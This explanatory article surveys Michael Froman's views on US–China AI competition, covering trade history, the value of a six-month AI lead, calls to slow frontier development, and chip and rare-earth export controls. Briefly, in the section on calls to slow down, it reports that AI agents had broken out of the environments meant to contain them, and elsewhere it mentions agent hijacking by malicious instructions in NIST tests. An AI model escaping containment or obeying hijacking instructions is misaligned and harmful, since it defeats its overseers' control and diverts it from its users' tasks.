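# Michael Froman on US–China competition in artificial intelligence

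## Who is Michael Froman, and how does he see the rivalry with China?

Michael Froman (born 1962) is an American lawyer and former trade official who has headed the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organisation, since June 2023. From 2013 to 2017 he was US Trade Representative, the cabinet member who negotiates the country's trade agreements. He writes a weekly foreign policy column in which artificial intelligence (AI) has become a recurring subject, often as an area of competition between the United States and China.

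Froman is not a technologist. In late 2025, the podcast host Jordan Schneider asked him whether he had been using AI to research or write, and he answered "Not really" (ChinaTalk, *CFR's Mike Froman on Détente 2.0 and Running a Think Tank*, 2025). His views on AI and China draw heavily on trade policy and the Cold War.

### Career and platform

Froman first studied the Cold War. He wrote his undergraduate thesis at Princeton on US–Soviet arms control and his doctorate at Oxford on détente, the easing of tension between the two countries. He then planned to spend two years in government and two practicing law before becoming a law professor, as he recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Mike Froman* (2024). He stayed in government for seven years, part of that time as chief of staff to Robert Rubin, Bill Clinton's Treasury secretary, and later followed Rubin to Citigroup.

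Froman held the posts that matter most for his views on China under Barack Obama. He coordinated international economic policy at the White House from January 2009 to June 2013, then served as Trade Representative until January 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography, *Michael Froman*. As Trade Representative, he concluded the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among twelve Pacific countries that left China out. Donald Trump abandoned the pact in 2017, but Froman (2025) still defends it in *After the Trade War* as "a U.S.-led alternative to Chinese economic power". He also led the American side in talks with China on an investment treaty, which by his account was more than 90 per cent complete when the first Trump administration stopped negotiating.

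Froman helped to carry out the policy of engagement with China, which he writes did not change the country as Americans had hoped. He told ChinaTalk that the large standing dialogues between the two governments took thousands of person-hours and produced communiqués that he doubts achieved much. He shares some of the Trump administration's scepticism about such dialogues.

After a period as a CFR fellow, he joined Mastercard in 2018 as vice chairman and stayed until CFR recruited him as president. His column, "The World This Week", comes out on Fridays through CFR and the newsletter platform Substack. He publishes his longer arguments in *Foreign Affairs*, CFR's magazine. CFR takes no institutional positions, so Froman's columns and the fellows' papers do not represent the organisation's views, and the fellows often disagree.

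Froman says that CFR accepts no money from governments and no research funding from companies. Companies can join as members and send employees to events, but he told ChinaTalk that they cannot influence the research agenda. The safeguard he describes covers only research funding. Froman also sits on Disney's board and on an advisory board at the investment firm General Atlantic.

Froman came to AI through this work on economics and security. In a March 2025 interview with TIME, he ranked the AI race with China "very high" among CFR's topics because it combines economic security, technological leadership and national security. His trade background shows even when China is not the main subject. *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, his September 2026 column, compares public unease about AI with the long dispute over globalisation. In both cases, he writes, people fear for their jobs, see the gains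 going to a narrow group, and feel that they have less control over their own lives. He argues that globalisation moved decisions to strangers in faraway places, while AI moves them to a system that nobody fully understands. The column also adapts a line he wrote in 2025, that nobody leaves a Walmart thanking the World Trade Organization (WTO) for low prices, by replacing the WTO with globalisation.

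### The terms he uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A further goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Froman defines as self-improving AI that surpasses human thinking and can do real-world knowledge work. Building either takes processing power, called compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

A model's weights are the billions or even trillions of internal parameters, adjusted during training, that determine what output it gives for an input. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, alter and run the model, which is then called open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Froman interviewed the CFR fellow Chris McGuire,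 who called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model at the time.

In trade, export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreigners, or require a licence for it. A chokepoint is a product or process that one country controls and others cannot quickly replace. Froman cites critical minerals, rare earths and magnets as Chinese chokepoints, and access to US technology and the US market as American ones. He compares the resulting stalemate with nuclear deterrence.

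### What he took from détente

Froman's doctoral work became a book, *The Development of the Idea of Detente* (1991, though ChinaTalk gives 1992). According to the publisher's synopsis, American administrations from Eisenhower to Reagan wavered between believing that the United States had to transform the Soviet Union to live with it and believing that it had to coexist with the Soviet Union as it was.

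Those who hoped for transformation relied on what Froman calls positive linkage, in which the United States would cooperate with Moscow where their interests overlapped and use the Soviet stake in that cooperation as leverage where their interests clashed. Froman concluded that this had not worked well, because success on common interests "did not easily translate into success in areas of divergent ones". A government that signs an arms treaty for its own safety has little reason to make concessions in a regional war in return.

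Froman also wrote in the book that nothing hurt détente more than the American public's impression that the Soviets were exploiting it. A policy of coexistence therefore has to be reciprocal for voters to support it, and it has to rest on reasonable expectations.

Schneider suggested that Washington had repeated its Soviet mistake with China for another 25 or 30 years. Froman partly agreed, but said China differs from the Soviet Union "first and foremost because of our economic interdependence", since China is a major part of the world economy and the Soviet Union never was. In principle, that gave positive linkage a better chance. American negotiators could try to use China's interest in steady trade to make progress on other issues, or build on cooperation over climate change, which both governments at one point regarded as a shared interest. In practice, the results were "relatively limited"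 because Chinese leaders would not let goodwill in areas of cooperation affect how they pursued their interests in areas of conflict.

His contrast between China and the Soviet Union is mainly about trade, but another difference may matter more for AI. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is a study of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. It attributes the Soviet lag to an economic system that could not absorb, spread or commercialise the technologies it did obtain. Chinese firms, by contrast, are getting hold of banned technologies and innovating with them. If that is right, the Cold War record makes technology controls look more effective than they were, because Soviet inefficiency caused much of the lag.

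Froman asks today, as he does in his book, whether the United States can change China's course or must accept China and write "rules of the road". He leans towards rules, but he also complains that the two governments are not discussing China's export-led growth, excess capacity or subsidies. Schneider objected that he and Froman had just agreed that using diplomacy to transform another country was a fool's errand. Froman replied that he wanted China and the rest of the world economy to be able to coexist "without undue tension", not to transform China domestically or make it collapse.

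The distinction is weaker than Froman suggests. Subsidies and export-led growth are close to the centre of how the Chinese state runs its economy, so asking Beijing to change them means asking for considerable domestic change. His own history of positive linkage gives little reason to expect that.

### "And China won"

In March 2025 Froman published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "China Has Already Remade the International System", which starts from the failure of engagement. Eurasia Magazine's *China leads, US adapts in new global trade order* (2025) sets out its argument.

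American policymakers assumed that China would liberalise once it joined the world trading system. The reforms of Deng Xiaoping and Jiang Zemin gave them grounds for hope, but China changed course under Hu Jintao, and Xi Jinping "effectively ended the era of 'reform and opening'". Meanwhile, China's share of global manufacturing value added rose from 9 per cent in 2004 to 29 per cent in 2023, with the help of subsidies, industrial policy and strict controls on foreign investment. China largely ignored American complaints about these practices.

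The United States then began to copy China. Trump's first administration raised the average tariff on Chinese imports from 3 per cent to 19 per cent. Joe Biden kept many of those tariffs and added others, and both administrations adopted large industrial policies. The summary singles out electric vehicles. Chinese models cost as much as 50 per cent less than American equivalents and account for nearly 60 per cent of global sales. Froman treats even the defensive tariffs against them as an admission of defeat. He concludes that in the contest over who writes the rules, "the battle is over, at least for now. And China won."

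In *How China Won*, the column that accompanied the essay, Froman calls the policy that the United States has copied from China "nationalist state capitalism". It consists of protectionism, restrictions on inbound and outbound investment, subsidies and industrial policy. He leaves open whether the United States can carry out this policy as well as China does.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes the first step, that the original hope was reasonable. ITIF's *The Era of Global Free Trade Is Over* (2026) argues that the United States would never have let the Soviet Union into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, because private American firms would have had to bargain with state trading monopolies. It holds that Washington should have applied the same logic to China. Froman defends the hope on the grounds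 that Chinese leaders in 2001 were carrying out a painful restructuring of large parts of the economy, and that reform looked irreversible.

Tan's *How the WTO Changed China* gives Froman some support. When China was preparing to join, some officials wanted free-market liberalisation, so there was a real reform camp to bet on. Others favoured the state-backed strategy that Japan and South Korea had used, and local governments could bend or subvert whatever Beijing decided. ITIF can still answer that a bet on one faction needed stronger safeguards, and Froman comes close to conceding this. He writes that the WTO's rules on subsidies and state-owned companies were weak, and that reform was "all but impossible" because any single member could block a change.

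The more serious problem is the inference that China has won because other countries are imitating it. Froman himself writes in the column that China's growth depended on a benign international environment, and that American officials had warned for decades that this environment would disappear unless China changed its policies. It is now disappearing. China depends on exports, so it has not obviously won when its largest customers put up trade barriers, even if those barriers resemble its own.

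Washington may not have learned its unilateral approach to trade from Beijing. In *After the Trade War*, Froman traces Trump's tariffs to a "strong preference for unilateral action" and a belief that bilateral trade deficits are an existential threat. He also writes that Trump in his first term wanted to return to the period before the WTO, when the United States used its economic weight as it liked. That precedent is American, and the tariffs of April 2025 applied to scores of countries besides China.

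A related criticism is that Washington has overreacted. *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, likens the Trump administration's interventions in private industry to the panic over Japan in the 1980s and calls them "unwarranted and counterproductive". Froman has a fair reply to the comparison with Japan, which is that China's scale is far greater. Its surplus in manufactured goods approached $1 trillion in 2024, far beyond anything Japan or Germany reached, and he cites a United Nations estimate that puts China on course for 45 per cent of world industrial output by 2030. Those figures show that the challenge is large, but not that China caused the American turn or gains from it. His evidence supports the narrower claim that the United States failed to change China and has given up many of the rules it once wanted China to follow.

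In *Trump now plays by China's rules*, Zakaria (2025) warns that the United States is trying to beat Beijing "by becoming Beijing." By August 2025 Froman was expressing a similar concern, saying that if the two largest economies ignore the rules, other countries will follow. He thinks the old system cannot be saved and wants to replace it with overlapping coalitions of like-minded countries. Some would open trade with one another, while others would secure supply chains or restrict trade for security reasons.

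He also faults the Biden administration for expanding export controls and investment restrictions on strategic industries such as semiconductors without fully working out the "guardrails and limiting principles" that would keep the list of protected technologies from growing into ordinary protectionism. Froman accepts that the United States will want to keep some technologies out of China's hands, but he objects that nobody has settled where the list should stop.

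## Does he think it matters who leads in AI, and should the race slow down?

In his column of 10 October 2025, *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman writes that Americans tend to picture a race to AGI and take comfort from being ahead. David Sacks, Trump's "AI czar", had said China was "maybe" three to six months behind. Froman doubts that anyone can be certain of the figure and asks how much such a lead would matter.

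Froman asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, since companies steadily release better models and the crossing point may not be obvious. He then asks whether it matters who gets there first if the two countries arrive perhaps six months apart, "other than to feed the vanity of the entrepreneur" who does it. He asks what would have to happen in those months to put the winner in a categorically different position. He also wonders whether the United States is pursuing the wrong goal, because China may be pursuing a different one.

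The difficulty of recognising AGI is the least damaging of these points, because a government gains from a better model whether or not it counts as AGI. But the difficulty does weaken the case for policies that treat AGI as a single event that ends the race. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Obama, also told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that there is no finish line and so "no such thing as winning the race".

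### Frontier models and factories

Froman questions the idea of a finish line in the AI race because the United States and China are following different strategies. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, data centres and ever larger language models, in the hope of explosive growth and scientific discovery. China builds large models too, but "by choice or by necessity" it puts more weight on diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across the economy. His examples include factory machines that inspect parts or predict their own breakdowns, and Wuhan's "city brain", which links traffic cameras and other sensors with self-driving vehicles. Much of this runs on small models that need far less compute than a frontier chatbot.

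His robot figures are sound. He says China has roughly 2 million industrial robots and installed 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) lists 2,027,000 robots in China and puts the 295,000 installations at 54 per cent of world demand. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports 34,200 installations in the United States.

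The robot figures are less clear evidence about AI. An industrial robot can weld car bodies for years without any machine learning. Froman predicts that these robots "will all be powered or augmented by" small Chinese AI applications. China's almost ninefold lead over the United States in installations is also much smaller per worker, because China employs several times as many factory workers. The figures do show that Chinese industry buys automation on a huge scale, which gives it many places where it could use AI.

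Froman's comparison of models needs more correction. He cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. By his account, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 20 per cent in software engineering, 35 per cent in operating costs and an order of magnitude in "various cybersecurity screenings". NIST did find that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks. The 35 per cent figure is for one American reference model, which cost that much less than V3.1 for similar performance. The order of magnitude is a twelvefold difference in vulnerability to agent hijacking, where malicious instructions divert an AI agent from its user's task, and NIST's figure came from a different DeepSeek model, R1-0528.

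The cost advantage has not held for every Chinese model. When NIST tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it cost less than other models of similar capability, though it trailed American models on some tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. But McGuire told Froman that Moonshot charges more for Kimi K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for certain versions of their flagship models.

Froman also says China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which ran from 2021 to 2025, aimed to embed AI across 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027, 90 per cent by 2030 and 100 per cent by 2035. The first two figures match the "AI Plus" policy that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. But that policy set targets for the penetration rate of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, not for the share of industrial sectors using AI. It called for a rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per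 cent by 2030. For 2035 it named only the general aim of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society", with no figure of 100 per cent. These targets also don't show how widely AI is actually used. Froman has the direction right, though. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, steers AI research towards physical applications, with robots as the main driver.

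The best support for his argument comes from economic history. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that great powers rise and fall depending on how well they adapt general-purpose technologies across many industries. On this view, pioneering a few leading sectors matters less. The CFR fellow Sebastian Mallaby similarly says in CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that the race may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

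But even if diffusion matters, China will not necessarily do it better. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Froman can easily imagine "armies of entrepreneurs" spreading AI through the American economy without a plan.

The two strategies also overlap more than his contrast suggests, because a country can only spread the abilities its models have. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips, almost all of which come from American firms, so wide use of China's best model requires the computing power that Froman expects small applications to do without. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (February 2026), Froman put the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent, but warned that the figures probably understate China's capacity.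 In the October column he concludes, with suitable modesty, that both strategies have merits and that Americans should be "less confident and less complacent" about what their lead in models means.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

Estimates of the gap have stayed in the range of months. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, McGuire told Froman that China was staying around six to eight months behind. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint US–UK government assessment that Froman and McGuire discussed put its cyber abilities closer to six months behind. In late September, in CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, McGuire gave a range of six months to a year. Sacks and McGuire didn't use the same measure, so the difference between McGuire's numbers and Sacks's three to six months may not mean that the gap widened. None of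 these estimates is Froman's own.

Six months of progress is worth more now than when he wrote. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If Chinese models follow the same curve six months later, the ratio between leader and follower is:

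2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

So if the best American model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, the top of METR's range for public models, a model six months behind can do tasks that take about eight and a half hours. With an eight-month lead, the American model can do tasks 4.7 times as long as its rival can, and with a full year, about 10 times as long. In March 2025 METR had estimated that task length doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a six-month lead meant tasks only 1.8 times as long.

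A threefold ratio still leaves Froman's question open. The follower reaches the same level half a year later, so the leader gains only what it can do in those six months and keep afterwards. Having AI that can handle software tasks three times as long also does not make a country three times as strong. Armies and factories usually take far longer than six months to reorganise around a new tool, and by then the rival has it too.

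The best answer to Froman starts from his own definition of AGI, which includes self-improvement. If AI takes over building its successors, the leader's progress speeds up first and a six-month gap could grow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's containment policy partly to the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Froman does not discuss this possibility in his column, although he asks what could happen during the gap.

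The case that leading matters is less speculative in cyber operations. Furman told Sweet that in cybersecurity and military espionage "the second best just may not work". A state with the better model could find flaws in a rival's software before the rival's own tools did. The secrets it stole, and any hidden access it planted, would remain useful after the rival caught up.

Furman also gives the best case for Froman's side. He compares progress in frontier models to raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to a few racing drivers when everyone else can manage with 100. Users can switch easily between ChatGPT and Claude, so AI companies may never have the lock-in that made Google and Facebook dominant. Each country will also learn from the other's advances and copy them.

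Froman's doubt therefore holds up fairly well for the ordinary economy, where a good model that many firms use may be worth more than the best one. It is much weaker for hacking and espionage, which his column does not separate from the economic case.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the leading labs to pace frontier model development. Researchers had warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and AI agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote about coordinating to slow development "as needed". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that neither company had begun a formal pause. In a CFR analysis, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin wrote that the industry's competing incentives could make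 a slowdown unlikely.

Froman responded on 18 September by comparing AI with globalisation. He draws parallels over jobs, unequal gains, lost control and a sense of inevitability. He thinks the shipping container and broadband did more to create globalisation than any trade policy. In his view, the drive for productivity gives AI similar momentum, and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human involvement adds to it. He complains that the debate has almost ignored benefits such as medical research and personalised learning. But he is unconvinced by the optimists' vision of life on a universal basic income, because people draw meaning from work.

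This comparison explains the politics of AI better than its dangers. Cheap imports put people out of work, but unlike AI, they raised no concern about machines ignoring human instructions. Spreading the gains more widely might reassure workers without making AI agents any easier to control.

Froman's own account of Washington's turn to tariffs and industrial policy also gives reason to doubt the claim of inevitability. If governments could turn back globalisation after decades of momentum, the momentum behind AI does not prove that they cannot slow it.

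Neither government seems inclined to slow the race. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and in *Much Ado About Nothing*, Froman (2026) thought they seemed "aligned on the crucial question of AI". Trump dismissed any slowing, saying "whoever wins AI, WINS", and China appeared similarly reluctant. The two countries did set up a dialogue on AI. Froman called it "a positive step" but doubted that it would produce jointly agreed guardrails, which fits his low opinion of the large dialogues he once helped to run. He also worried that a president who prizes stability might be less tough on China in other areas, such as chip exports.

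By early December 2026 the dialogue had given him little reason to change his mind. Axios reported in September that Washington had also announced a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would go further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts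 who expect new American curbs on AI chips to test the wider truce.

McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before he turned to AI, thinks an agreement to govern AI development is "exceedingly unlikely" for now. Most US–Soviet treaties, he writes in his CFR article, came when the two sides were at overall parity, and the treaties preserved that parity. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was lopsided, eliminating 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it because he had concluded that his country could not afford to keep racing. McGuire knows of no state that accepted limits on a vital technology while it still hoped to catch up, and China still hopes to. He therefore wants Washington first to convince Beijing that it cannot win.

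Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but would use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal. McGuire's order of events is risky because the most dangerous systems could arrive while Washington is still extending its lead. His history also has different implications if Froman is right about the six months, because two countries separated by a lead that changes little are close to parity, the condition under which most of those treaties came about.

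Froman himself wants better AI rules at home and welcomes talks with Beijing, but he has not endorsed slowing down or asked the laboratories to do so. In his mid-2026 column *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he called a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence "rather draconian" and joked that Anthropic's latest model might write a solid first draft. He also called the American system for regulating AI "wholly inadequate" and described a trade-off between safety and progress, "particularly in the context of competition with China". He listed slower productivity growth and cyberattacks among the possible consequences of failing to fix that system.

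His October 2025 argument ought to make him more open to the idea. If a six-month lead brings no decisive advantage, giving up part of it does little harm, and Trump's reason for refusing to slow down is much weaker. Froman reported that reason in September 2026 without testing it against his own question. The steps under discussion are also small compared with the lead. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. If every American laboratory did the same and lost a full six weeks of progress while China lost none, a six-month lead would shrink to a little over four and a half months, and the ratio in task length would fall from 3.2 to 2.4.

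## What does he think export controls on chips and minerals achieve?

Froman regards export controls as a security measure that governments should use sparingly. He has also come to see them as a weapon that both countries can use. Washington can withhold the most advanced AI chips, and Beijing can withhold minerals that manufacturers need for chips, magnets and missiles. He thinks neither side can escalate without suffering harm itself, and that this balance might calm the relationship.

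### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, mainly by how powerful they are. It also decides how to treat applications. It refuses nearly all of those under a presumption of denial, while an exporter that meets the conditions for case-by-case review has a real chance of approval. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese plant from making advanced chips for a Chinese customer.

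In August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 to China. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). On 7 October 2022 BIS issued general rules on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, which it revised a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

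Nvidia responded to the 2023 revision with a new chip, the H20. Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips, told Schneider in *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia kept it just below the new limits but gave it the best memory available, because the rules did not restrict memory bandwidth. Trump banned H20 sales to China in April 2025. China was by then restricting exports of minerals and magnets in a wider trade dispute, and Trump reversed the ban three months later, The Japan Times reported. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20.

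In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the BIS rule that followed in January, moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sales were slow to start, and CSIS's *Export Controls* found that rules in both countries appeared to be stalling them.

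The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

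12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

That is small compared with the clusters that train frontier models. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

The rule came out of a public fight inside the administration. Sources told Caputo and Curi (2026, *Scoop*) that Trump had approved chip curbs three times while his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled them. Bessent openly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China (Schifrin, 2026, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*). In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

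Congress was investigating how banned chips had reached China. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he probably became aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking chips there. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang would not say how many had gone to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Megaspeed had been able to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence because on paper it was not Chinese. Huang said he had not known at the time that it was diverting chips. McGuire writes that investigators will determine whether Nvidia knew about the diversion or knew that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company.

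In early December 2026, American companies could still sell H200s to China under licence, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Bessent saw no need to restrict the older chips further, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). McGuire expected Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months.

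### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Froman took his clearest position on export controls after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In *Celebrating the Arsonist* (2025), he called the American agreement to loosen them "one of the more troubling parts of the deal". He wrote that governments had traditionally kept such controls out of trade talks because the controls exist to keep the most critical technologies from adversaries and should not serve commercial ends. The H20 decision mixed security with commerce, since Washington approved the chip sales and took 15 per cent of the revenue. His objection is sound, because a fee does not make the chips safer if they endanger national security, and if they don't, the government has no security reason to restrict them.

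He also doubted the main argument for selling American chips to China, that Chinese companies would become "addicted" to them and so give Washington leverage. He wrote that, in the long run, China seems "hell-bent on achieving semiconductor self-sufficiency".

Froman has said less about the H200. In May 2026, when Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales to about ten Chinese technology companies, he noted in *Beyond Taiwan, a 'Decent Peace' at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that people in both countries were arguing over the sales, but took no side. His objection to the H20 deal should apply more strongly to the H200, which is a more powerful chip and carries a larger fee. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the Nvidia affair of November 2026.

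ITIF argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that selling the chips takes revenue from Chinese chipmakers and pays for American research into the next generation of chips. Sales also keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Moving to Huawei's alternative causes costly delays, and developers who have moved may not come back. ITIF opposes the 25 per cent fee because it makes American chips harder to sell. It also says China does not need H200s to compete, since it already has about a quarter of the world's data centre capacity, against 44 per cent for the United States. But Froman's figures for AI supercomputers, 15 per cent for China against 75 for the United States, are more relevant to training frontier models, and they show a much larger Chinese shortage.

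McGuire wants the opposite policy, and his argument starts from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He told Froman in a July 2026 interview that a company can send a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and train its own model on the answers, which replaces a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost. He said the United States probably cannot stop this, but a Chinese developer still needs compute for the rest of the training and for serving its model to customers. McGuire would therefore cut China off from American compute. Froman, who was interviewing him, did not endorse the proposal.

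McGuire said that all three frontier American labs and the White House have accused China of distillation on a massive scale, and that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude when prompted. This suggests copying but does not show how much of K3's ability came from it. McGuire's argument holds whatever the amount, as long as distillation cannot replace all of training. He also cited a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Chinese developers still depend on American hardware, but the controls did not keep them from getting it.

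Events since 2025 count against the addiction theory, so Froman's doubt looks justified. After Washington allowed H20 sales, Beijing told companies to stop buying the chip, and CFR's *Trump Approves China Chip Sales* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on the H200 as well. ITIF takes the H20 episode as proof that the American ban had suited Beijing. But the episode also shows that the Chinese government can decide how much its companies depend on Nvidia, so the leverage ITIF hopes for would be weak.

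McGuire's policy also has a drawback, because any gap in the market helps Huawei. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* makes this point about the period when Chinese companies were not buying H20s. A cut-off makes most sense if the next few years matter far more than the decade after. Froman has not said whether he believes this, and his doubt that a six-month lead matters suggests he might not. He could still object to the sales on military grounds, since he mentions military competition in the same passage. Washington has not settled the matter either. The Institute for Security and Technology's memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) asks what end state the controls are meant to produce and how to measure their success.

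### "Big square, great wall"

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced export controls of its own, on a larger scale than before. It had already restricted gallium and germanium, which are used in advanced chips and sensors, and graphite, which is used in batteries. The new rules covered rare-earth magnets and the know-how for making them. China claimed authority over goods made anywhere in the world if they contained at least 0.1 per cent Chinese heavy rare earths, or if the maker had used Chinese mining, separation or magnet technology. Licence applicants would also have to submit product schematics, which Froman called a powerful way to get at foreign companies' intellectual property.

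The Biden administration had described its export controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. In the second half of his column on the AI race, published the next day, Froman called China's controls a "big square, great wall". He argued that Washington had spent years restricting the most advanced chips, while Beijing had taken control of the materials used to make them. Although the United States could cut China off from "the chips of today", he wrote, China could make future chips much harder to build. He quoted his CFR colleague Rush Doshi, who likened China's rules to the American Foreign Direct Product Rule "with Chinese characteristics".

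The timing in Froman's contrast is open to question, because China's mineral controls are, if anything, the ones that work today. They can hurt almost at once, since a car factory stops without magnets, but their effect should fade as other countries build refineries. Chip controls do most of their damage over years, as a country falls further behind in compute.

His comparison of the yard and the square holds up better, though American controls have expanded. The November 2026 rule on remote access has no minimum share, so it can cover American items inside a foreign product however small a part they make up. But it applies to a narrow list of advanced computing goods, while the Chinese threshold would have covered a vast range of ordinary manufactured goods.

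Froman suggested that China might have made the move to damage American AI, to have something to trade away, or to gain leverage on unrelated issues such as Taiwan. Brookings' *What happened when Trump met Xi* points to a more immediate cause, which he did not mention. Beijing was retaliating against Washington's recent expansion of its Entity List rules, which impose licence requirements on named companies. The expansion would have brought in thousands more firms connected to China.

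If China meant its October rules as a bargaining chip, they worked. At Busan, China agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States agreed to the looser export controls that troubled Froman. On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). China never suspended the licence requirement it introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths. These include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric vehicles and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

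### How he would loosen China's hold on minerals

A week after the AI column, Froman set out remedies in *China, the United States, and a Critical Chokepoint on Minerals*. He writes that rare earths are not rare, and that the main chokepoint is refining and processing rather than mining. China has up to 90 per cent of the world's processing capacity, and more than 99 per cent for three rare earths used in heat-resistant magnets. It built this position through decades of subsidies, real innovation, and prices too low for foreign competitors to survive. It also helped that rich countries did not want such a polluting industry at home.

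Private money alone will not solve the problem, because an investor who spends billions of dollars on a refinery has to fear that Chinese producers will cut prices as soon as it opens. Froman therefore backs price floors, which guarantee the producer a minimum price, and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to take the output. He also supports tax breaks and lighter regulation. His model is the Defense Department's July 2025 deal with MP Materials, an American rare-earth company. The department paid $400 million for a 15 per cent stake, set a price floor and promised to buy output. Froman wants allies to make similar investments in parallel, with help from American development and export finance.

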